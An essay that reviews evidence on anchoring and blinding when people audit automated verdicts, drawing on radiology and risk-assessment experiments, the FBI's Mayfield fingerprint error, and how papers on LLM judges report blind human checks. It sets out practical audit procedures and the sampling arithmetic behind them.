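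The value of an extra look is easy to underestimate. Ciatto and colleagues paired their radiologists' unaided readings and counted a case as recalled if either member had recalled it. The pairs found 46.1 percent of the cancers and recalled 26.1 percent of the healthy women. One radiologist with the program found 42.1 percent and recalled 23.9 percent, even with the counting rule that favoured the program. Another person's reading isn't the same as a second look by the same person, but if a trial gives radiologists a second look only when they have the program, the program's measured benefit will include whatever they would have found by looking again.

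Asking radiologists why they changed an answer can help separate these effects. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, saw an AI's output and could then revise their ratings. The reasons they gave for changing a rating were split fairly evenly between the AI pointing out something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than their own first judgment, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

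## Does forming a judgment before seeing the verdict protect the reviewer?

Some of the trainee radiologists who revised their mammogram ratings did so because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. If a reviewer does this when the machine is wrong, the audit can miss an error that the reviewer had already found. In a hypothetical audit, a model gives 100 wrong verdicts, and a reviewer who judges the cases first disagrees with 80 of them. After seeing the verdicts, the reviewer switches to the model's answer on 30 of those 80. The audit finds 50 errors if it counts only the final answers and 80 if it counts the first judgments.

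The reviewer will also drop some mistaken objections. Suppose the model gave 900 correct verdicts as well, and the reviewer at first contradicted 90 of them.

| | Objections at first | Dropped after seeing the verdict | Objections at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong verdicts | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| 900 correct verdicts | 90 | 72 | 18 |
| All 1,000 verdicts | 170 | 102 | 68 |

Seeing the verdicts reduced the reviewer's wrong labels from 110 (20 missed errors and 90 unfounded objections) to 68. But the final labels miss 30 model errors that the first judgments caught, a loss for anyone measuring the model. The model's true error rate is 10 percent. Counting every objection as an error gives a rate of 17 percent from the first judgments and 6.8 percent from the final ones. Counting only the objections that an adjudicator who is always right would confirm gives 8 percent and 5 percent.

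This reviewer only switches toward the machine's verdict, but reviewers can also switch away from it, for instance if they pass an answer, then read the machine's reasons for passing it and find them absurd.

### Measuring changes of mind

Researchers who study AI advice often collect a first judgment so that they can measure how much the advice changes it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the standard procedure, the Judge-Advisor System. In the paper's version, participants read a profile of a person, make a yes-or-no prediction and rate their confidence, then see an AI's prediction with a written explanation and answer again. To learn whether answering first changes how people use advice, researchers also need a group that sees the advice from the start.

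For yes-or-no verdicts, the simplest measure is the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the reviewer adopts the machine's verdict. In the invented example, the reviewer switched in 102 of 170 disagreements, or 60 percent. Separate rates for wrong and correct verdicts are more informative. This reviewer gave up 38 percent of the objections to wrong verdicts and 80 percent of the objections to correct ones.

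For numerical judgments, researchers use the weight of advice, also called influence:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (machine's value − first)

A reviewer who first gives an answer 80 marks, sees the model's mark of 40 and settles on 60 has moved halfway to the model's mark, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. A value of 0 means the reviewer ignored the model, and 1 means the reviewer adopted its mark. When the reviewer's first mark is close to the model's, a small revision can produce a very large value, so researchers usually leave those cases out.

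Neither calculation is possible in a concurrent review, because the reviewer makes no judgment before seeing the verdict. Over-reliance and under-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect AI advice and rejecting correct advice, can still be counted. But these counts combine mistakes caused by the advice with mistakes people would have made anyway. The reviewer in the example accepts 50 wrong verdicts, but had already made the same mistake in 20 of those cases before seeing the verdict. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, compares over-reliance rates with those of a control group that saw no AI suggestions. In that group, "over-reliance" can only mean making the same mistake as the AI.

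How often people override advice is also a poor measure of how many errors they catch. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI in 30.5 percent of trials, and the AI was right in more than two-thirds of those trials.

### Veterinary radiologists who kept their first answers

In the X-ray experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars each made 1,320 yes-or-no diagnoses (33 for each of 40 images). Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight made their own diagnoses before seeing it. The researchers balanced the groups by experience, with a median of nine years in both.

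The researchers set the ground truth using labels from 10 to 13 other radiologists who had examined each image independently. They counted a finding as present if at least half of those radiologists had reported it. By that standard, 7 percent of the findings were present, while the AI flagged 11 percent.

| | Saw the AI from the start | Diagnosed first |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
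| Reported a finding that the AI flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Reported a finding that the AI did not flag | 7% | 8% |
| Final diagnosis correct | 91% | 90% |
| Correct when the AI was right (clearer findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong (clearer findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

The "clearer findings" are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least. On a yes-or-no finding, a radiologist who is right when the AI is wrong has caught its error, so the last two accuracy rows give the miss rate and the false-charge rate. Radiologists who diagnosed first missed 34 percent of the AI's errors and disputed 6 percent of its correct output, compared with 38 percent and 4 percent for the others. Those who diagnosed first therefore agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. The 4-point difference in errors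 caught could easily be due to chance, since the standard errors of the two figures are 4 and 2 points.

In an audit, the difference in false charges would matter more. If the AI were wrong on 6 percent of findings, as it was across the whole experiment, then at these rates the radiologists who diagnosed first would report errors in 9.6 percent of findings and the others in 7.5 percent. About 0.2 points of that 2.1-point difference would come from catching more AI errors, and the rest from false charges.

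The red triangle, which appeared only when the AI's confidence reached 60 percent, provides stronger evidence that the visible output swayed people. Findings just above and just below that threshold should look similar, so a sudden jump in how often radiologists report them suggests that the triangle influenced them. Fogliato and colleagues estimated a jump of 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start and 11 for those who diagnosed first. The second group made nearly all its diagnoses before any triangle appeared, so most of its jump probably has another cause, such as a curve in the data that the researchers' straight-line model fits badly. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a better estimate of the triangle's effect than the full 24 points.

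The radiologists who diagnosed first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses. In 47 cases they added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in 18 they removed one that it had not. They switched to agreeing with the AI in about 5 percent of their initial disagreements with it. Because so few diagnoses changed, the table comes close to comparing first judgments with concurrent review.

The form may account for some of the difference between the groups. It set every finding to "no" by default, so a "no" could mean that the radiologist had looked for the finding or had never thought of it. A triangle visible from the start would remind a radiologist to look. Radiologists said the AI helped most with minor or incidental findings, and their diagnoses showed the same pattern. Those who saw the AI from the start reported 76 percent of the flagged noncritical findings, compared with 65 percent among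 those who diagnosed first. For critical findings, the figures were 67 and 65 percent.

Diagnosing first did not measurably slow the radiologists down. Those who diagnosed first averaged 191 seconds per image, and the others averaged 189. But individual averages ranged from just over one minute to more than six, so a group of 19 could be too small to show a real difference.

### Three experiments with laypeople

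Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, gave online workers short profiles of criminal defendants or borrowers. For defendants, 1,156 people estimated the risk of missing trial or being arrested before it, and for borrowers, 732 people estimated the risk of default. Some participants saw only the profile, some saw an algorithm's estimate beside it, and some made an estimate, saw the algorithm's and then estimated again. Each estimate scored 1 − (estimate − outcome)², so a 30 percent estimate for a borrower who repaid would score 0.91.

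| Average score | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Saw the algorithm from the start | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Judged first: first estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Judged first: final estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People who judged first ended up more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's estimates from the start, but the gains of 0.008 and 0.011, though statistically significant, were tiny. Judging first also didn't help people tell when to trust the algorithm. They relied on its good estimates no more than on its bad ones.

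A similar experiment found almost no gain in accuracy from predicting first. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, had 531 online workers predict whether offenders in Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years. After 14 practice cases, each person judged 25 offenders with help from an algorithm that was right about 66 percent of the time. Those who made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's were right in 57.6 percent of their final answers, compared with 57.4 percent for those who saw it from the start. Both groups agreed with the algorithm in 65.4 percent of cases.

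Participants in this experiment also estimated the probability of re-arrest, with a different result. Those who judged before seeing the algorithm's estimate were initially 18.8 points away from it on average. Those who saw it from the start were 16.1 points away, which suggests that it pulled them closer. But once the first group had seen it and revised their estimates, they were closer still, at 13.3 points. The researchers had expected anchoring to leave the people who saw the algorithm's estimate from the start closest to it, so they concluded that there was no anchoring.

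*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found a much larger effect. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested what to remove, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the right ingredient. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others worked under one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which required them to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

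| When the AI was wrong | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% | n/a |

The middle column pools the three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another. The result therefore supports making people think before they see advice, but it doesn't isolate the effect of answering first. Even with a forcing design, people did far worse on these questions than people who had no AI.

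If people who answered first did about as well as the pooled figure, and their first answers were as good as those of people without AI, then they dropped almost half of their correct answers after seeing the wrong suggestion. That would be a somewhat larger share than the 30 of 80 that the reviewer dropped in the invented example.

### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict comes from what the researchers counted. Buçinca and colleagues also reported accuracy across all questions, whether the AI's suggestion was right or wrong. By that measure, people picked the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with the forcing designs and 56 percent without them. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, these averages imply that the forcing designs lowered accuracy from about 72 to 67 percent when the suggestion was correct. The veterinary radiologists who diagnosed first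 caught more of the AI's errors but also disputed more of its correct output, a weaker version of the same pattern. Overall averages can hide both changes, as they can in radiology trials.

The tasks also gave people different chances of recognising a mistake. In the meal experiment, the overlooked ingredient was visible in the photograph. People can't tell from an offender's profile that a particular forecast will turn out wrong. Participants in that task were right only 57 percent of the time, so they had few well-founded objections that judging first could protect. Grading a chatbot's answers against a marking guide is more like the meal task, provided the reviewer can check the answers.

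Expertise may matter too. In the re-arrest experiment, people changed 10.2 percent of their yes-or-no predictions after seeing the algorithm, while the radiologists changed 0.7 percent of their diagnoses. The radiologists had much more knowledge to rely on, but their form and task were also different. *AI Knows Best?* compared expert tutors with lay crowdworkers on the same questions. When the AI gave only a label and the label was wrong, the tutors followed it 66 percent of the time and the crowdworkers 75.5 percent. That comparison covers only expertise, so it doesn't show whether experts gain more from judging first.

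Language models can give reasons for their verdicts, unlike a simple marker such as a red triangle. In *AI Knows Best?*, adding written reasoning to the AI's suggestions made people follow more of the wrong ones, while highlighting passages had no reliable effect. A chatbot can also answer the reviewer's objections. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, cites evidence that such exchanges can help people rely on AI more appropriately but can also lead them to accept wrong advice. A reviewer who has made a sound first judgment may therefore find it harder to keep to it when a model argues against it than when they see only a conflicting label, though these results don't test that.

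### Is the first judgment blind?

A reviewer who expects to see the verdict may put less effort into the first judgment, as the eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues suggests. None of the four experiments compared here isolated this effect, but Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton tried to prevent it. They paid a bonus for accuracy, and for people who predicted first, they counted only the final answers. They did not tell participants this because they wanted them to put equal effort into both answers.

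Reviewers might also misreport their first judgment on purpose. Agarwal and colleagues excluded systems that collect a person's view first and then combine it with the AI's from their analysis, partly because people might exaggerate to get their way. They did not measure whether people do this.

Another problem is that seeing the machine's output on earlier cases changes first judgments on later ones, and Green and Chen found direct evidence of this. Participants who saw the algorithm's estimate after giving their own made their first estimates from the same profiles as people who never saw the algorithm, yet scored clearly higher, at 0.772 against 0.750 for defendants and 0.799 against 0.757 for borrowers. About 70 percent of their total improvement for defendants, and 75 percent for borrowers, was present before they saw the algorithm's estimate for the case.

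Green and Chen attribute this to training. First estimates for defendants improved over the 40 cases, and those for borrowers improved sharply after the first case. A single estimate can't have taught people much about lending, so they probably learned roughly how high the risks usually were. First predictions did not improve this way in the re-arrest experiment, where participants had already practised on 14 cases and learned each outcome. That practice may have left them less to learn from the algorithm.

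An auditor needs the reviewer to disagree with the machine where it is wrong, so learning from the machine can do harm even when it raises the reviewer's accuracy. Suppose that 60 of a model's 100 wrong verdicts come from one misreading of the marking guide. A reviewer who initially catches 80 percent of errors sees the model make this mistake repeatedly and concludes that its reading must be correct. From then on, the reviewer's first judgments catch 32 of the other 40 errors but none of these 60. The log shows no switches on the recurring error, because the reviewer now agrees with the model before seeing its verdict.

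That example is conjecture. Green and Chen showed that people learn something from repeated exposure to an algorithm, but not that they learn its characteristic mistakes. The re-arrest experiment included a small test of lasting effects. For the last offender, everyone saw the algorithm's estimate from the start, and the two groups gave similar answers. But with one case per person, the test could detect only a large difference. It also measured how people used the estimate, not how they judged without it.

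Reduced effort would make first judgments worse, while practice can make them better, so an average over many cases may hide both effects. Comparing reviewers who will see verdicts with blind reviewers on the first case in a session would isolate the effect of expecting help, because neither group has yet seen a verdict to learn from. Differences on later cases would also include the effect of learning.

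### Holding on to the first answer

Making people commit first could also lead them to reject the machine when it is right, and the results from the veterinary radiologists give some reason to worry about this. The AI matched the expert standard on 94 percent of findings, and the radiologists who diagnosed first did so on 90 percent. The two finally disagreed on about 11 percent of findings, so the AI must have been right in roughly two-thirds of those disagreements. Yet the radiologists had given up only one in twenty of their initial objections.

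Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis takes effort, and they cite research on people's reluctance to reverse decisions. One of those studies found that people regretted reversals more, even when they led to better results. But the radiologists may also have reconsidered and still disagreed, especially since the researchers had chosen images on which experts often differed.

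The radiologists' requests for second opinions suggest that those who diagnosed before seeing the AI's output gave it less weight. When radiologists reported a finding the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its output from the start asked for a colleague's opinion 11 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for those who had diagnosed first. For critical findings, the rates were 22 and 9 percent. The rates varied widely between radiologists, and some never asked for a second opinion.

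In the re-arrest experiment, by contrast, people who predicted first made final predictions closer to the algorithm's than people who saw its prediction from the start. They also said the algorithm had led them to revise 59 percent of their probability estimates, compared with 36 percent in the other group. Writing down a first estimate may have made them more aware of the algorithm's influence.

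A yes-or-no answer can stay the same despite such a change. On average, people in that experiment moved 37 percent of the way toward the algorithm's estimate, so someone who started at 80 percent and saw an estimate of 40 percent would move to about 65 percent and could still answer "yes". People who judged first changed about one in ten of their yes-or-no answers, and their agreement with the algorithm rose only from 61.7 to 65.4 percent. These figures imply that about 7 percent of all answers switched toward the algorithm and 3 percent away from it. Some people may not have realized which yes-or-no answer the algorithm's estimate supported, because the screen showed only a probability.

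The distance between a verdict and a person's first judgment may also affect whether they accept it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites several studies in which people gave less weight to advice that was further from their initial view, and one in which clinicians moved toward an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed at first. If an office wants the best final labels, stubborn reviewers make those labels worse when the machine is usually right. Their stubbornness doesn't harm an auditor who counts first judgments, and it may even help one who has only the final answers, because stubborn reviewers drop fewer correct objections.

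### Rare errors, long documents and months of use

In all these experiments, participants encountered machine errors often. The meal AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions and the re-arrest algorithm on about a third. The veterinary AI was wrong on only 6 percent of findings, but nearly half of its flags were false, or more than one per image. Reviewers might have little reason to keep an objection to a model that is wrong once in a hundred cases.

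Testing this would require many reviews. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70 to 80 percent, researchers would need about 290 wrong verdicts in each group. With an error rate of 1 percent, that means about 29,000 reviews per group, unless they raise the error rate by planting extra errors.

The evidence on experts is also thin. Only eight radiologists in the X-ray experiment made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output, and no group worked without the AI. Green and Chen included a group that never saw the algorithm's output, but they studied laypeople making forecasts. In a trial closer to an audit, experts would review the same cases under blind, concurrent and sequential designs. The trial would report their first and final answers separately for cases where the automated verdict was correct and cases where it was wrong.

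Long documents could change the result in either direction. People in the re-arrest experiment typically spent 10 to 20 seconds on a profile and about 9 seconds on the revised prediction. A reviewer who has read a 40-page transcript and then sees an unexpected verdict may need to reread much of it to decide which judgment is right. Some reviewers might avoid that work by accepting the verdict, and others by keeping their first answer.

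How useful reviewers find the machine's verdict after making their own judgment may also change over time. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start found it useful on 36 percent of images, while those who diagnosed first found it useful on 17 percent. The gap was under 10 points on the first five images and about 30 points on the last five. The experiment lasted only two sessions of 20 images, so it can't show whether people who judge first would eventually stop looking at the AI's output, or would trust it so much that their first judgment became a formality.

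## How are reviewers blinded in practice?

To blind its reviewers, the chatbot company has to keep the people who know the verdicts apart from the people who judge the answers until every label is in. An audit could run like this:

1. An analyst who will not review any cases saves a copy of the model's verdicts and removes duplicate answers. The analyst then draws a random sample from both passed and failed answers and notes each answer's chance of selection.
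2. The analyst gives every sampled answer a new random number, shuffles the answers, and stores the list that links numbers to verdicts where reviewers can't open it.
3. The analyst copies the customer's question, the chatbot's answer and the marking guide into the review file, and leaves out the model's verdicts, scores, explanations and highlights.
4. Reviewers label each answer without consulting one another. Software saves each label with the time and locks it.
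5. Once reviewers have finished the whole batch, the analyst joins their labels to the verdicts and counts the mismatches.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems carry out long data analyses, describes a blinded check of 450 verdicts from its automated judge. Annotators saw the question, the correct answer, the system's response and the judge's instructions, but not the judge's score or reasons. The correct answer did not reveal the judge's verdict, because it was the same whatever the judge had decided.

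Removing duplicates can shrink a sample considerably. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had people check a model that sorted moral advice into five kinds of verdict. They started with 100 responses but compared the model with the human raters on only the 59 left after duplicates were removed.

The analyst also has to choose which verdicts to check. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), automated judges made several small decisions to produce each final label. The researchers had people check the final labels, because a label could be wrong even if most of the decisions behind it were right.

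Joining labels and verdicts only at the end of the batch keeps earlier verdicts from influencing later labels. Reviewers who see the verdict after each answer can learn the model's patterns and apply them to the next case, as people seem to have done in Green and Chen's experiment. A reviewer who clicks the wrong button can still add a correction before the join, as long as the software keeps both entries.

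### Clues that reveal the verdict

Reviewers can often work out a verdict that the screen doesn't show. They can do so most easily when the queue holds only answers that the model failed, and they then expect to find faults. Reviewers of such a queue also never see the bad answers that the model passed. Mixing in passed answers solves both problems. Lawyers do this in some US lawsuits when they check the results of a large document search. They combine documents coded as relevant and as irrelevant into one sample, and withhold the earlier coding from the lawyer who reviews it.

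The order of the cases can also reveal verdicts, for example if the software sorts answers by the model's confidence and the first fifty are all very bad. So can a file name like "fail_0312" or a link to the live system, which shows the verdict. Formatting is easier to overlook. If the company exports failed answers from a different database, their line breaks may differ.

People leak verdicts as well. A reviewer who also handles complaints may remember which answers the model failed, and a manager may mention that this month's batch looks bad. Researchers who review their own judge's work may be able to guess its verdicts because they know, for example, that it fails every answer without a source. For *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a Microsoft paper, two of its authors labelled 100 items without seeing the judge's verdict or reasons, a separate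 computed score, or the names of the model and method that had produced each item. Hiding the names was sensible, because anyone who knows that the judge passes nearly everything from one model can guess its verdict from the name.

### Oversampling rare flags

Suppose the company has another model that flags answers promising a refund the customer is not owed. It flags 200 of the 10,000 answers. A random sample of 500 would contain about 10 of them, too few to show how often the flags are wrong. The analyst therefore draws 100 flagged answers and 400 unflagged ones and shuffles them together. Each sampled answer then stands for a different number of answers in the full set:

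| | All answers | Sampled | Wrong verdicts in sample | Weight | Estimated wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 100 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 9,800 | 400 | 8 | 24.5 | 196 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 38 | | 256 |

Dividing 38 by 500 gives an error rate of 7.6 percent, but the weighted estimate is 2.6 percent. The extra flags let the company estimate that about 30 percent of flags are wrong, with a margin of roughly 6 points, compared with 28 points from a sample of ten. The margin on the overall rate hardly changes, because most of the errors are among the unflagged answers.

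The unusual sampling rate can reveal the flags. Flagged refund promises make up one in five answers in the sample but only one in fifty in ordinary work, and an experienced reviewer will notice the difference. The analyst can disguise them by also oversampling unflagged answers that mention refunds. If there are 600 of those and 100 go into the sample, each sampled answer gets a weight of 6. Every kind of answer must have some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for kinds that are never sampled.

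The *LongDS-Bench* audit shows how much the weights can change the disagreement rate. The blind annotators disagreed with 22 of the 225 "correct" verdicts and 9 of the 225 "incorrect" ones, or 6.9 percent of all 450. The weighted rate would be 9.2 percent if the judge had marked 90 percent of all responses correct, and 5.7 percent if it had marked only 30 percent correct.

Kappa changes even more. It is 0.86 in the balanced sample but would be 0.63 if 90 percent of the verdicts were "correct", even if the judge did just as well on each kind of case. The Microsoft researchers balanced their sample, with 50 passes and 50 fails, to remove this effect. Balancing makes the judge easier to compare with others, but a company still needs the weighted figures to know how far to trust its own stream of verdicts.

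Another option is to give reviewers hard cases and the natural mix of cases in separate packets. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026), which used language models to judge whether simulated users' replies were genuine follow-ups, did this with blinded annotators. On the natural mix, one judge agreed with people 94 percent of the time and a weaker one 79 percent. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats the human check as the second stage of a planned sample and gives formulas for how many cases people should review. It criticizes the common practice of comparing experts and judges on whatever cases are convenient, then using high agreement to justify dropping the experts.

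### Asking reviewers to guess

After reviewers lock a batch, the company can test the blinding by asking them to guess the model's verdict on each answer. Medical researchers run a similar check by asking patients in a drug trial which treatment they think they received.

A reviewer who hasn't seen the model's verdicts can still guess them correctly more than half the time. If the model passes 80 percent of answers, she will be right 80 percent of the time by always guessing "pass". She will usually do even better by guessing that the model agreed with her, because they both judged the same answer. The company should therefore compare her guesses only among answers that she gave the same label.

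Suppose a reviewer marked 400 answers acceptable, of which the model passed 380 and failed 20, and she then guesses the model's verdict on each. If her own label is her only information about the verdicts, she should guess "fail" at about the same rate in both groups. If she guesses "fail" for 12 of the 20 the model failed (60 percent) and 38 of the 380 it passed (10 percent), she has some other information about the verdicts.

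The reviewer may be guessing the machine's verdict from the answers themselves. A rude but accurate reply looks like something a model would fail, and noticing that is not a leak. The company can ask her how she guessed, or give the same answers as plain text to someone outside the project and ask them to guess the verdicts. If the outsider guesses just as well, the clue is probably in the answers and not in the file names or the queue. With 20 failed answers, guesses close to chance are only mildly reassuring, because a small leak would not show up.

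### Planting wrong verdicts

A company that lets reviewers see the verdicts can measure how many errors they miss by planting some, as Eckman did with her address lists. The company takes answers that experts have already labeled, attaches the wrong verdict to each, and adds them to the ordinary queue. If reviewers accept 45 of 100 planted errors, the miss rate is 45 percent, with a margin of error of about 10 points, and the company can use that rate to correct the reported error rate. It can measure the false-charge rate in the same way by adding expert-labeled answers with correct verdicts.

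In a blind review, answers with settled labels show how often the reviewer is wrong without seeing the machine's verdict. Planting wrong verdicts tests nothing, because the reviewer never sees them.

The planted errors have to resemble the machine's real ones. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues missed 18 percent of garbled digits but 69 percent of errors of definition, so a company that planted only garbled digits would have greatly underestimated how often they missed errors of definition. Real errors from an earlier blind audit are better to plant, but they may be easier to catch than the errors nobody found in that audit.

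Planting too many errors might well make reviewers more suspicious. If a queue of 500 answers has 50 real errors, adding 100 answers with planted errors would raise the error rate from 10 to 25 percent. Spreading the planted errors over several months avoids this. The company should tell reviewers that some verdicts are tests, without saying which, and restore the correct verdicts before anyone acts on them. The warning may make reviewers more careful, in which case the measured miss rate will understate the miss rate from before the warning.

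### The Mayfield fingerprint

A mistake in 2004 gave forensic laboratories strong reasons to take blinding seriously. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), a computer search of the FBI's database put Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, on a list of candidates for a fingerprint from a bag of detonators found near the site of the Madrid train bombings. The FBI Laboratory then matched the print to him, and the FBI arrested him that May. About two weeks later, Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and the FBI withdrew its match.

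Two more FBI examiners had studied the prints after the first one, and both knew his conclusion. In its original 2006 report, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General recounts that a panel of outside experts said this had "tainted" the two examiners' work. The panel recommended blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know what the first decided. The Inspector General was less sure about the cause and found no compelling evidence that the verification procedures had introduced bias, according to slides from NIST, the US standards agency. The two prints were unusually alike, so a blind verifier might have made the same mistake, but the Inspector General still recommended blind verification.

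The FBI now requires its examiners to finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before they look at any known print. This change was partly a response to what the Inspector General called circular reasoning, in which examiners who had seen Mayfield's clear print began to find its details in the blurred one. The laboratory now also requires blind verification in some cases, including those that depend on a single identification, according to the passage quoted in Forensic Resources' *Review of the FBI's Progress Responding to the Recommendations*.

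A laboratory can undo blind verification by sending only matches to a second examiner, because the request then reveals the first examiner's conclusion. A queue of only failed answers reveals the automated verdict in the same way.

In 2015, Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed **linear sequential unmasking**, a stricter version of the FBI's first change. The examiner studies the crime-scene evidence, records its features and a level of confidence, and only then sees the suspect's sample. The examiner can make limited revisions afterwards but must document them. This sequential design first hides the suspect's sample, but a colleague's verdict can still sway the examiner unless the laboratory hides that too. A person reviewing a chatbot could similarly write down what a good answer must contain before reading the chatbot's answer.

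The evidence that these measures work is mostly indirect. In 2006, Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the same expert had matched years earlier, but said it was the pair wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match. The experiment was tiny and the hint was strong, but it shows that experts can be swayed by what they believe about an earlier conclusion.

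In a larger 2011 test by Ulery and colleagues, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. They declared false matches in 0.1 percent of comparisons between different people's prints and wrongly excluded 7.5 percent of true pairs. No two examiners made the same false match, so a blind second opinion would have exposed every false match and most of the wrong exclusions. The test included no verifiers who knew the first examiner's conclusion, so it can't show how much of that benefit depends on blindness.

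In 2015, Ulery and colleagues also studied what examiners do after documenting a blurred print. In 90 percent of the matches they declared, examiners had added or removed features on the blurred print after seeing the clear one. Recording a first analysis didn't stop them from revising it, but it made the revisions visible. In the one false match, the examiner had added almost all the matching features after seeing the clear print.

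Wrongful matches are so rare that it would be hard to show from casework that blind verification prevents them. According to the NIST slides, a review of the FBI's earlier cases that rested on a single print found by database search turned up no false matches.

### How researchers check language-model judges

Researchers now routinely use a language model to grade other models, and many have people check a sample of its verdicts. Ten papers from 2025 and 2026 describe this check differently. Five state that the reviewers were blind to the verdicts, and a sixth states that reviewers made their own judgments before seeing them. The other four don't make clear in their main account of the check whether reviewers were blind. Papers that highlight a blind check are easier to find, so the true share is probably lower than six in ten.

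*LongDS-Bench*, the Microsoft paper and *Beyond the Assistant Turn* are three of the five. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two annotators labeled 400 short answers, half of which the grader had marked correct, without access to the grader's labels. The grader's kappa with the two annotators was 0.97 and 0.93, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.95. The answers were easy to check because the annotators had a reference answer for each one.

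The fifth, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), compared a model's grades with those of human annotators who could not see them. The model graded 299 responses for whether they agreed with the user when they shouldn't have. Its agreement with the human majority was good (kappa 0.84), but in all 24 disagreements the model flagged a response that the majority did not. It flagged 52 percent of responses, compared with 44 percent for the majority. If the annotators had seen the model's labels and deferred to them in half of those disagreements, the gap would have shrunk from 8 points to 4.

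In the sixth paper, *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators with business-school grading experience wrote their own marking checklists and graded answers before seeing the automated grades. Their scores correlated at 0.54 with the automated ones. After seeing the automated scores, they rated 96 percent of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. Graders often accept a mark they would not have given, so both results can be true. But reporting only the 96 percent would have made the automated judge seem to agree with the experts much more than their own marks suggest.

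The four less clear papers mostly give sample sizes and agreement. In *SciIntBench* (2026), three people "independently labeled" 1,000 responses, using the same rubric as the automated judges. "Independently" could mean that they didn't see the judges' verdicts, or only that they didn't confer. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) used five annotators for 198 outputs, and four of them were co-authors. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva deliberately included extra ambiguous cases in their sample and had two people check it.

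For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked a judge's verdicts on whether 270 responses from a model were unsafe. They found 26 violations that the judge had missed. The paper reports this as one in ten, which is the share of all 270 responses, but the judge missed about 13 percent of the actual violations. If the experts could see the judge's labels, the true miss rate may be even higher.

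Reviews of medical research suggest that incomplete reporting is common. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* covered 142 studies in which people evaluated model outputs. Of these, 29 percent stated that the evaluators were blinded, 14 percent stated that they were not, and 56 percent gave no information. Blinding here meant that evaluators did not know whether a text came from a person or a model, not that they were kept from seeing an automated verdict on it. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reviewed 49 studies that used language models as judges. In 13 of them, no human experts checked the judge, and the rest used a median of three experts.

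Developers who build training data have different aims from auditors, and their "human" labels may involve a lot of machine help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes how annotators at Skywork AI decided which of two responses people would prefer. A language model had written notes on each pair, including the qualities to look for and a guideline for that case. Annotators could also consult chatbots, though the protocol forbade relying on them entirely. Skywork used the resulting labels to find its reward model's mistakes. The labels are human decisions, but they are not blind judgments in the sense an auditor needs, because a guideline written for one case can easily hint at an answer.

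Some annotation projects use the sequential design. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels what texts in several languages reveal about their writers, shows annotators the model's output only after they have recorded a first judgment, citing the risk of anchoring.

### Hiding the source but showing the labels

In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) used a weaker kind of blinding. Earlier human annotators and GPT-4 had each labelled the distorted thinking in messages to therapists. Three psychology experts reviewed 101 messages on which the two sets of labels disagreed. They saw both labels for each message, in random order and without their sources, and chose one, both, neither or part of one.

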